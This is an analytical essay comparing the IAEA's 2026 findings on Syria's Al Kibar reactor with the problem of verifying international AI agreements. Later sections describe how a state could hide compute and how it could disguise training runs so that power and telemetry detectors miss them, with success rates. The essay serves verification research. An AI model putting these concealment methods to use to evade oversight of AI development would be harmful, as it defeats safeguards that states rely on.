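The two locations in the last row are probably the second and third related locations. The American representative in Vienna told the Board that the agency had confirmed the fuel plant and had received Syrian cooperation on two additional locations connected with the reactor's construction and dismantling (SANA's *US says Syria sets example in meeting nuclear non-proliferation obligations*, 2026). If they are the same places, inspectors visited the site where reprocessing was planned and found no equipment for it.

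The cooling works added fairly little, because satellite images had shown the pipes in 2007 and inspectors had seen the pumps running in 2008. Syria also gave the IAEA design information that describes the installation as a decommissioned reactor, after Assad's government had denied for years that there had ever been one. This declaration is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the new government had little reason to defend Assad's story and good reason to please Washington, which was lifting sanctions. The fuel is better evidence than the cooling works or the declaration, because the government could not have produced it just by declaring a reactor.

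Grossi's team also visited a place that held large quantities of graphite, according to Axios. Workers may not yet have installed it in the reactor, which would answer Behrad Nakhai's question about the missing graphite. If so, the reactor was further from starting up than Grossi implied when he called it "almost completed". The graphite may instead have been spare, or Syrians may have salvaged it from the ruin. Knowing its weight would help to decide between these explanations, since Yongbyon's core contains about 300 tonnes of graphite.

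### One full load of fuel

The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium in about 800 channels. In 2011 the IAEA estimated that Al Kibar had 843 channels. If each held as much as a channel at Yongbyon, a full load would weigh about 53 tonnes. Syria's 55 tonnes of rods would have filled the reactor once and left a few spares.

The two figures match closely, although the number of channels came mainly from photographs and satellite images and the weight of the rods came from inspectors who examined them in person. The match also counts against Jeffrey Lewis's suspicion in 2008 that Al Kibar was quite a bit smaller than Yongbyon, unless Syria had made much more than one load.

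The Institute for Science and International Security had come close to the right amount years earlier, when it warned in 2013 that Syria might hold as much as 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Nobody outside Syria had seen the stock, so the institute probably based its figure mainly on the fuel load of the similar reactor at Yongbyon. The figure's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the comparison with Yongbyon was sound than that anyone outside Syria knew what was in the store.

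The other 18 tonnes, about a quarter of the metal, were scrap and waste, which a factory produces when it casts and machines rods. A country that had bought finished rods from North Korea would have had no reason to own this much scrap, which supports the IAEA's finding that Syria made the fuel at home.

Syria did make fuel for the reactor, though no fuel plant was known before 2026. Some sceptics had taken that gap as a reason to doubt the whole case, and others had thought it meant the reactor was no immediate danger. It is less clear how close the reactor was to starting, because the press accounts of the IAEA's findings give no date for the fuel rods. Most of them probably existed by September 2007, since Syria had little reason to make more once it no longer had a reactor to put them in. Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, told the broadcaster Al Sharq in August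 2026 that his analysts had thought the reactor was about two months from operating.

### Scoring the four judgements of 2007

| Judgement | Confidence level in 2007 | Standing after the 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Right |
| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | Very probably right, though the IAEA's findings do not test it directly |
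| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium | Probably right; the new evidence is indirect |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | Somewhat more likely than it seemed in 2007, but unproven |

The first judgement no longer depends on the photographs from Othman's computer, because 55 tonnes of clad uranium rods have been found behind walls in Syria. A very determined sceptic could still argue in 2025 that one government had forged the photographs and that everyone else had interpreted the site in light of them, but a forger could not have put the rods there. Syria's only declared reactor is a small research model that burns highly enriched uranium, so the rods had no use in the country other than as fuel for the reactor at Al Kibar.

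*IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA confirmed Al Kibar was "very likely" a reactor, the phrase it used in 2011. The other reports leave out "very likely". Sonia Farrey, the British representative, told the Board "we now know" that Assad's government had built a reactor (Farrey, *Syria*, 2026). The difference in wording matters little now that Syria has filed design information for a reactor and inspectors have counted its fuel.

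#### North Korea's part

The IAEA's findings are relevant to North Korea mainly because of the type of reactor. According to the European Union, the agency confirmed that the reactor at Al Kibar was similar to the one at Yongbyon. But analysts already believed that in 2007, and the reporter's objection about Calder Hall still applies.

The fuel plant is more useful because it fits an older piece of evidence. Chon Chibu, the North Korean in the street photograph with Othman, ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon. If Syria was setting up a plant to make the same kind of fuel, Chon would have been an obvious person to consult. That doesn't prove that he gave any help, but in 2007 analysts knew of no fuel plant in Syria for him to advise on.

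In new testimony, an anonymous former director at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre told Al Sharq that North Korea had supplied "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance", and that Syria had supplied the site, security and infrastructure. His colleague said the project's staff knew only their own part of it, so the former director may have been repeating what others told him. Yadlin said in his interview that the pictures from inside the reactor showed several North Koreans. This supports Makovsky's account of the photographs, though the ones showing North Koreans are still not public.

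Together, these findings justify more than the medium confidence that the third judgement had at the time of the strike. They add much less support to the second, which covered ten years of contacts, because stored uranium rods are not evidence of who visited Damascus in 1997.

#### The weapons purpose

On 7 September Grossi told reporters that the reactor was "very efficient in the production of fissile material" that Syria could have used directly in weapons. He called it a very serious proliferation concern, but said in the same answer that intentions "cannot be judged". He was describing what the reactor could do, without claiming to know what Assad wanted.

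Grossi had earlier gone further, telling the Associated Press that some of Syria's activities were, in the agency's judgement, "probably related to nuclear weapons", according to Arab News' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*. He may have become more careful because the Board was about to vote, or he may have been answering a different question. Neither remark shows that inspectors have found any work on a warhead.

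The planned reprocessing is the most important new evidence about the reactor's purpose. In 2007 the lack of a reprocessing plant was a main reason for the low confidence, and Syria now seems to have at least picked a place for one. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because even a peaceful operator would eventually have had to reprocess this kind of fuel. Inspectors have also apparently found no equipment, so the finding must rest on documents, witnesses or intelligence that the IAEA has not made public.

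The invented odds from the 2007 calculation can show roughly how much this should matter. They started at 4 to 1 that a Syrian reactor was for weapons, and fell to 3 to 1 when analysts failed to find a reprocessing plant. Suppose Syria would have planned reprocessing nine times in ten if it wanted a bomb and six times in ten if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the plant never got beyond a plan, there was nothing to find in either case, so the failure to find it no longer counts against a weapons programme. Multiplying the original 4 to 1 by 1.5 gives 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, compared with 75 per cent before. Someone who thought a peaceful Syria would hardly ever have planned reprocessing would get a higher figure.

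Kelley, the former senior inspector, draws a different conclusion. He told AFP that there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria, and that the aim may have been to make plutonium for North Korea, possibly to sell to a third party (AFP's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, 2026). He is right that nobody has shown a Syrian warhead project, but his alternative fits the new findings less well. North Korea already had a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and would not have needed another in Syria, and it could have sent fuel from its own factory. Fuel production and planned reprocessing in Syria look more like signs that Syria wanted to control the plutonium itself.

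Other governments may still have had a claim on some of the plutonium. Al Majalla reports that an adviser to Israel's National Security Council told the Guardian in 2008 that Iran was to receive a share. The Bush administration did not endorse this claim, and the IAEA has not established that Iran took part. If the claim were true, the reactor would have been for weapons, but not only Syria's. The fourth judgement did not distinguish this possibility from a reactor meant only for Syria's weapons.

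Hayden's low grade has therefore held up reasonably well. His belief that the reactor was for weapons now seems more likely to be correct, but he was right that his analysts had too little evidence for it. Nineteen years later, even with access to the site and the fuel, the head of the IAEA still would not say in public what Assad had intended.

### What the Board left open when it closed the file

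On 9 September 2026 the Board ended its finding of non-compliance against Syria by consensus, with no member objecting. The Board had been split when it made the finding in 2011. Jordan, which abstained in that vote, proposed the 2026 resolution with Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The decision closed an investigation that had lasted almost two decades, as Winnipeg Free Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past* (2026) reported.

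The Board had to decide whether Syria had remedied its breach of the safeguards agreement, which is a narrower question than the history of the reactor. Syria had broken the agreement by failing to declare nuclear material and facilities. It has now declared them, filed accounts of the material and let the IAEA install cameras where the material is stored. Those steps can end the legal breach even if nobody ever learns who drew up the plans for the reactor.

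North Korea's role is the largest gap. Grossi's inspectors have access to the evidence in Syria, but he said two days before the vote that nobody had tasked him with investigating North Korea's role further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (Pescali, 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) argues that the IAEA closed the case on the violations without identifying the North Korean suppliers, and that no UN panel remains to track Pyongyang's role. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the findings did not "fill in the missing information" about the reactor, the reprocessing project or North Korea's cooperation.

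Some of these questions could still be answered. Britain wants to know where the uranium came from. Syria had a pilot plant near Homs, built with IAEA help, that extracted yellowcake during phosphate processing, but 73 tonnes of metal is a lot for a pilot plant. The French analyst Pierre Razoux told AFP that Syria might also hold material that Iraq got rid of in the early 2000s, though he thought the store most likely belonged to the Al Kibar project. Uranium contains trace elements that vary with the ore, so laboratories may be able to narrow down its source. They could also compare the Syrian rods with Yongbyon's. If their dimensions and cladding alloy matched, that would be much better evidence of North Korean help than a similar-looking building.

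Witnesses will be harder to find. Brigadier General Suleiman, who managed the project, was shot dead in 2008. Othman left Syria after Assad fell, Al Majalla reports. Grossi said in 2025 that he wanted to talk to people involved in the old programme, but the project was compartmentalised to keep it secret, so few of them could describe all of it.

The Syrian Atomic Energy Commission, which Othman ran for decades, is still digging at Al Kibar in coordination with the IAEA, and the Nordic and Baltic states' *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026) noted that some sample results were still pending. The Board asked Grossi to report on the outcomes "as appropriate", which leaves the timing largely to him. Several governments also urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places a state has not declared. Syria had not done so when the Board closed the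 file.

### Nineteen years without finding the fuel

The intelligence services found the reactor before it ran, but international inspectors did not see its fuel until August 2026. A full load of fuel went uninspected somewhere in Syria for 19 years, most of them years of war.

Physical differences partly explain why the uranium was easier to hide than the reactor. Al Kibar needed a river, pumps, a large building and six years of construction that satellites could photograph. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes of solid metal would fill less than four cubic metres. Boxed rods take up more room, but once Syria had made them, it could hide them in an ordinary cellar. Natural uranium also gives off very little heat or radiation, so it needs no cooling pipes or thick concrete.

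Israel had also decided not to worry much about the fuel. Yadlin said the strike concentrated on the reactor's main building because any uranium Syria held would lose its value without a reactor. That judgement was sensible in 2007 but less reassuring over the long run. Rebuilding a reactor is harder than hiding fuel, but a government that did rebuild one, or a buyer who already had one, could have used the rods.

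Analysts had rightly suspected that there was more to find. By 2008, American intelligence had connected three other sites with Al Kibar. The IAEA now says that these included a fuel plant and a place for planned reprocessing. Outside analysts had also inferred a stock of about the right size. In September 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security could fairly say that the findings held no surprises.

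They did not know the location, and suspecting that a stock exists is of limited use to inspectors who don't know where to look. It is uncertain when Israel and the United States learned of Site 99. Israel had been watching it for about two years by August 2026, and must have known of it by the time it bombed the entrances soon after Assad's fall. An American official told Axios that very few people in either government were aware of it. If the yellowcake report reflects what the intelligence services believed, they knew where the material was but were partly wrong about what it was.

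The four locations that Syria opened to the IAEA in June 2025 evidently did not include the store. That September, Grossi still told the Board that he hoped to resolve the outstanding issues once his inspectors had visited Al Kibar and evaluated their samples. He may have known more than he could say in public. If he did not, and if Israel and the United States had kept Site 99 to themselves, the agency might have closed Syria's file while 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium were still behind the walls.

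## Whether a hidden AI data centre could be found

Thousands of AI chips in use can be as hard to hide as the reactor at Al Kibar, because they also need power, cooling and a building. Chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat, so a state could hide them as easily as Syria hid the reactor's uranium fuel.

An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain size. To enforce it, inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out what the chips were doing.

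### What large-scale training needs

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for months. Researchers commonly measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

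The largest sites now use far more power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

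Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so New Carlisle has to get rid of about 40 times the 25 megawatts estimated for Al Kibar.

Building a data centre also leaves traces. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Satellite images can show workers clearing the land and putting on the roofs. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that suppliers' records could also expose a hidden site, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

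AI chips come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Syria had North Korea as its supplier, but a state buying AI chips usually has to deal with companies that keep customer records.

A data centre also needs network links and skilled staff. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections within a site, and between sites if there are several. Staff can reveal the project, and their movements may attract attention, as the Yongbyon engineers' movements did.

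### Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories seldom have all three.

To estimate the site's computing power, analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products gives the heat that each unit can remove. Then:

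IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, implies about 212 megawatts.

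Most estimates are less exact. Epoch says about 80 per cent of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Where possible, analysts check the cooling estimate against permits, generators or a known number of chips.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

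Analysts use these methods to measure a site they have already found. To find one, Epoch relies heavily on news, company announcements and permits. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts also found the building at Al Kibar only after other intelligence had led them to part of eastern Syria. But Amazon was not hiding its data centres, and a state with a secret project would not announce it or publish its permits.

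Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch left out some of the rest deliberately, because it concentrates on large, recent sites. Even so, a site's absence from the database is very weak evidence that the site does not exist.

### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centres of different sizes with ordinary buildings. Their power figures assume H100 chips.

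| Computing capacity | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

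Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one test of a computer program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

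False alarms also make it harder to find a data centre in a whole country than to recognise one in a picture. Suppose a country has 500,000 large buildings, one of which is a hidden data centre. A program always recognises the data centre, but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other buildings. It will produce about 500 false alarms, probably too many for inspectors to visit, and the chance that any flagged building is the right one is only about 1 in 500. If an informant narrows the search to a district with 2,000 of these buildings, including the data centre, there will be about two false alarms. The chance then rises to about one in three, and inspectors could visit every flagged building.

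Knowing the region helped the analysts who searched eastern Syria, but they still could not explain the building they found. A hidden data centre could easily leave analysts with the same problem.

### Using an existing site

A state could put the chips inside an industrial or military complex that already has a large power supply and cooling equipment. Satellite images would show little new construction, and the extra heat might leave through cooling equipment that analysts had long associated with another use. A converted factory might need nothing as conspicuous as Al Kibar's new pipes to the river.

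Electricity records might reveal a hidden AI data centre, because a data centre tends to draw a large, steady load day and night. However, cryptocurrency mines and some continuous industrial processes do the same. The records also belong to power companies, and a government running a secret project could stop its companies from sharing them.

The project could generate its own electricity instead. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large site covertly. That would keep the site out of the grid's records, but a power plant and the heat it gives off are also hard to hide.

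AI data centres at military sites would also be difficult to identify. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to estimate China's computing capacity from the services it has to support, and finds that military use "leaves essentially no public trace". Spies and military satellites may see more, but analysts would expect secrecy at a military base whether or not it contained AI chips, so guards and fences there would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

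Putting a data centre underwater is a more unusual possibility. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes this as a proposed way to evade an agreement, but says it is unclear whether such sites could be large enough to train the most advanced models. Inspectors might use heat and sound as well as images to look for them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but it is a judgement based on limited public research, and they say that concealment needs more study.

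### Spreading the work over smaller sites

A state could divide its chips among many buildings, each too small to stand out. Some proposed agreements therefore set very low limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed one that would require the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, as its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. To stay within that limit, a state with 100,000 H100s would have to split them into 6,250 clusters.

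Spreading the computing across several smaller sites makes it harder to find by satellite, but the state still has to buy just as many chips, and it needs more buildings and more people who know about the sites. The sites also have to exchange results over long distances. Developers can use training methods that exchange results less often, but these may slow the work or produce a weaker model.

More sites also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose one large site has a 50 per cent chance of discovery in a year, while each of 100 small sites has a 2 per cent chance. If the small sites' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them is discovered is about 87 per cent. Finding one site might not reveal the others, but inspectors would then know there was something to look for. Dispersal would therefore protect a project best if each site looked harmless even after someone had found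 it.

### Renting computing abroad

A state that rents computing power does not need its own data centre. The chips can sit in a large, openly declared building in another country, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. Chinese developers already have a strong reason to rent, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be raising China's AI capacity by more than 60 per cent.

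When King wrote in May 2026, those restrictions still left China largely free to rent the chips it could not buy. The House Select Committee, a congressional panel on competition with China, lists dependence on foreign cloud computing among the results of China's weakness in making chips. An AI agreement that controlled only chip ownership would leave the same gap.

A state could avoid satellite detection by renting computing in a known data centre and hiding that it is the customer. It might rent through a front company or split its work among several providers. To find it, inspectors would look at contracts, payments and account records. Renting would still be risky, because the state would be trusting foreign businesses with its secret, and a host government that had joined the agreement could order them to cooperate with inspectors.

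### Counting the chips

Inspectors could also start from the factories and trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed under China with no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

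The limit is very high, since a million H100s would draw more power than the New Carlisle data centre. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. But even a rough limit would help them estimate how much they might have missed, and nobody outside Syria had comparable figures for uranium.

Chip records can miss a large share of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China despite American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity left no public evidence. Tighter tracking under an agreement would help with new chips but could not recover records of old ones.

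A state with its own chip factories would have less need for smugglers. It might divert chips from a declared factory before inspectors arrived, or try to build a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The most dangerous period is therefore the years before an agreement, when a state could build up a hidden stock of chips without anyone counting them.

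### Why the site needed keeps shrinking

Chips do more work per watt every year, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Both changes reduce the size of the site a secret project needs.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips improve by about 1.6 times a year. If a forbidden capability takes 100,000 H100s today, drawing 130 megawatts, the same computing would need about 32 megawatts with chips three years newer. If better algorithms also halved the computing required each year, a rate invented for this example, the site would need only 4 megawatts. Satellites would probably miss a site that small, though they could easily find one drawing 130 megawatts.

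Controls on new chips would slow this down. A state with only its old H100s would benefit only from better algorithms, and would still need about 16 megawatts after three years. Algorithms are harder to control than chips because a secret project can use published ideas without receiving a shipment.

The 10-megawatt detection limit becomes less reassuring as chips improve, because it depends on a site's heat and equipment, not on how much computing its chips do. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 10,000 H100s, but with chips three years newer it would have the computing capacity of about 40,000.

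### Estimates of the chance of detection

The most detailed published estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, argues that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of AI computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

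The scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing that China could hide. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, that both countries act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The group says its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain.

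That much computing would be hard to run undetected. Even with chips four times as efficient as the H100, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw roughly 490 megawatts. A state would need one of the world's larger data centres or about 50 sites of 10 megawatts each. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how many chips a state could secretly acquire than to how many it could secretly use.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) uses a figure of 1.5 per cent for the hidden share, and reports the group's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation does not show how soon anyone would find the project.

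The AI Futures Project also puts the chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough at less than 10 per cent in its scenario. Because this figure combines two conditions, it does not imply a 90 per cent chance of detection. If a hidden project had only a one-in-ten chance of progressing fast enough, the combined figure would be below 10 per cent even if inspectors almost never found such projects. A reader of the group's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

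These figures don't show how long a search would take. At Al Kibar, American analysts picked out the building only four or five years after construction began. Companies have built some of the largest AI data centres in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A hidden site might take longer to build, but agencies that took as long to notice it could easily be too late.

Governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. War on the Rocks compares this to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each side made a political judgement about how many inspections it wanted, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly limit only the largest sites, which are easiest to find, but falling costs would make that limit less useful every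 year.

### Looking for the people

American analysts noticed who was visiting Syria and suspected a nuclear project there before they knew where it was. People may be just as important in finding a small data centre, since satellites would probably miss it. Scher and Thiergart recommend using spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors.

Researchers have paid less attention to tracking where AI specialists work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and only two included monitoring researchers' employment. One of the earlier sets, by Wasil and colleagues in 2024, already included satellite and aerial surveillance, electricity monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

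Monitoring AI engineers would be harder than monitoring Yongbyon's staff. Few people knew how to run a reactor like Yongbyon's, so the staff's visits to Syria stood out. AI engineers are far more numerous and often change jobs, so one engineer's disappearance from public view would be very weak evidence of a hidden programme. If dozens of leading specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same district within a few months, the evidence would be much stronger, and analysts would know where to point their satellites.

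## Whether outsiders could tell prohibited AI work from permitted work

Analysts could tell from photographs of the inside of Al Kibar that it was a reactor. Similar photographs of a data centre would show racks of chips, cables and cooling pipes, but the racks would look the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that there is "a large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use.

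The reactor's design limited its uses, because a gas-cooled graphite-moderated reactor makes heat and plutonium and its owner cannot convert it into much else. An AI chip, by contrast, runs whatever program its operator loads. In training, the chips run data through a model, calculate how to change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors, and update them. In inference, when the finished model serves users, the chips only run data through it. Both jobs consist of "basic arithmetic operations", as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Developers also test models on the same chips, and a military model needs no special hardware.

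Some companies sell chips designed for inference, but outsiders cannot yet rule out training just because a site uses them. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post whose author trained a model on one of Amazon's inference chips. A prohibited run could also take place in a building that the operator has declared, on the same chips that served customers the week before.

The difficulty depends on what an agreement forbids. If it bans training runs above a certain size, inspectors have to establish what the chips computed and how much, which resembles the IAEA's task of showing that Al Kibar was a reactor. If it bans military models, inspectors have to establish what the models are for, which is closer to the harder question of what the reactor was for. Baker and colleagues suggest writing this kind of ban as a limit on data, such as weapons data, so that inspectors could check the data without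 judging anyone's intentions. They add that small models may be enough for narrow military uses, and a rule about large models would miss those models.

A limit on size is easier to check, but size is an imperfect guide to danger. A large model may be safe, and a developer can make an existing model more dangerous with further training that uses much less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that an agreement could limit either processing speed or the total number of operations. Counting chips gives a good idea of a site's speed but not of its total operations, because half as many chips can do the same run in roughly twice the time.

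### The Al Kibar evidence and its counterparts

Nobody has measured how often the features in this table occur in permitted AI work, so the last column is a judgement.

| Evidence at Al Kibar | Nearest counterpart at a data centre | How common in permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the Yongbyon reactor | Thousands of AI chips joined by fast links | Almost universal at large AI sites |
| Visits by North Korean nuclear staff | Leading AI researchers, perhaps from abroad, working for the operator | Common at AI developers, rarer at a site declared for other work |
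| No power lines, turbines or fuel tanks | No customers, no public product and little outside network traffic | Fairly common, because companies and governments also train and test models privately |
| Photographs of the reactor vessel | Authenticated records of a run above the limit | Very rare |
| Uranium fuel rods | Training data | Almost universal, though large collections of weapons data would be less common |
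| False walls and a refusal to let inspectors return | Guards, encryption and secrecy about code | Almost universal, though refusing an inspection that the agreement requires would be rarer |

The involvement of specialists would be a weaker clue than it was in Syria, because an AI researcher would do much the same job on a permitted model as on a prohibited one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can currently push the frontier forward, which makes them easier to watch. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. A secret project would then need fewer well-known people.

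A lack of customers would be more informative if it contradicted what the operator had declared. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. Each part of that claim is possible, but a company with no weather business would struggle to explain it.

Training data is a poor counterpart to the uranium rods, which had only one use in Syria. Large collections of text and code can be used to train many permitted models, and an operator can copy them onto drives that fit in a cupboard.

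Ordinary secrecy would also be weak evidence of prohibited work, since developers guard their weights and code from competitors and thieves anyway. Disguising training as inference would be the equivalent of Al Kibar's false walls. It slows the work down, and an operator doing only permitted work would have no reason to accept the delay.

### The rhythm of a large training run

The table arguably makes AI work look more uniform than it is. A large training run keeps thousands of chips synchronised for weeks or months. The chips draw a lot of power while they compute, then less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and a power meter outside the operator's control can record it.

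Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. They simulated the power use of a data centre running one dominant job and several small background jobs. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so they used a sonar method that tracks a changing frequency. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, and mistook inference for training 1 per cent of the time. The meter needed only two readings a second.

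They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well. Varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, though, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with one false alarm per thousand runs. In small experiments, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computing.

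These results are strong evidence that training and inference differ in ways an outsider can measure, but weaker evidence that any particular work is prohibited. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they acknowledge that other jobs with a similar cycle would set off the detector. Permitted training also has the same rhythm as prohibited training, so a signal that gives a likelihood ratio of 96 for training over inference could give a ratio close to 1 for a prohibited run over a permitted one.

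Inspectors would also have to estimate the size of the run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power readings to calculate an upper limit on how much hidden computation could have occurred. A limit below the agreed size can clear an operator, but a higher one does not prove a violation, because a site serving a popular model may use just as much power for just as long.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Developers increasingly use existing models to write training material for new ones, so a growing share of the work of making a prohibited model may be inference. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues think the distinction is too coarse to enforce most of the rules they consider.

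### Measurements on single chips

Sensors on individual chips can pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not seen. Training could be recognised mainly by a short dip in power when the chip updates the weights.

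Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, as a cheating operator might. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught at least 99 per cent of training under the fourth, except when the fourth involved updating only a small set of added weights and surrounding those updates with inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until they added a rule to detect the dip itself, which raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

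Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity, so inspectors would not need to install probes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, this method was about 98 per cent accurate on average but caught only 43 per cent of the best-disguised training. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software collects the readings. A dishonest operator could invent them, or replay old ones from a permitted job while the chip did something else.

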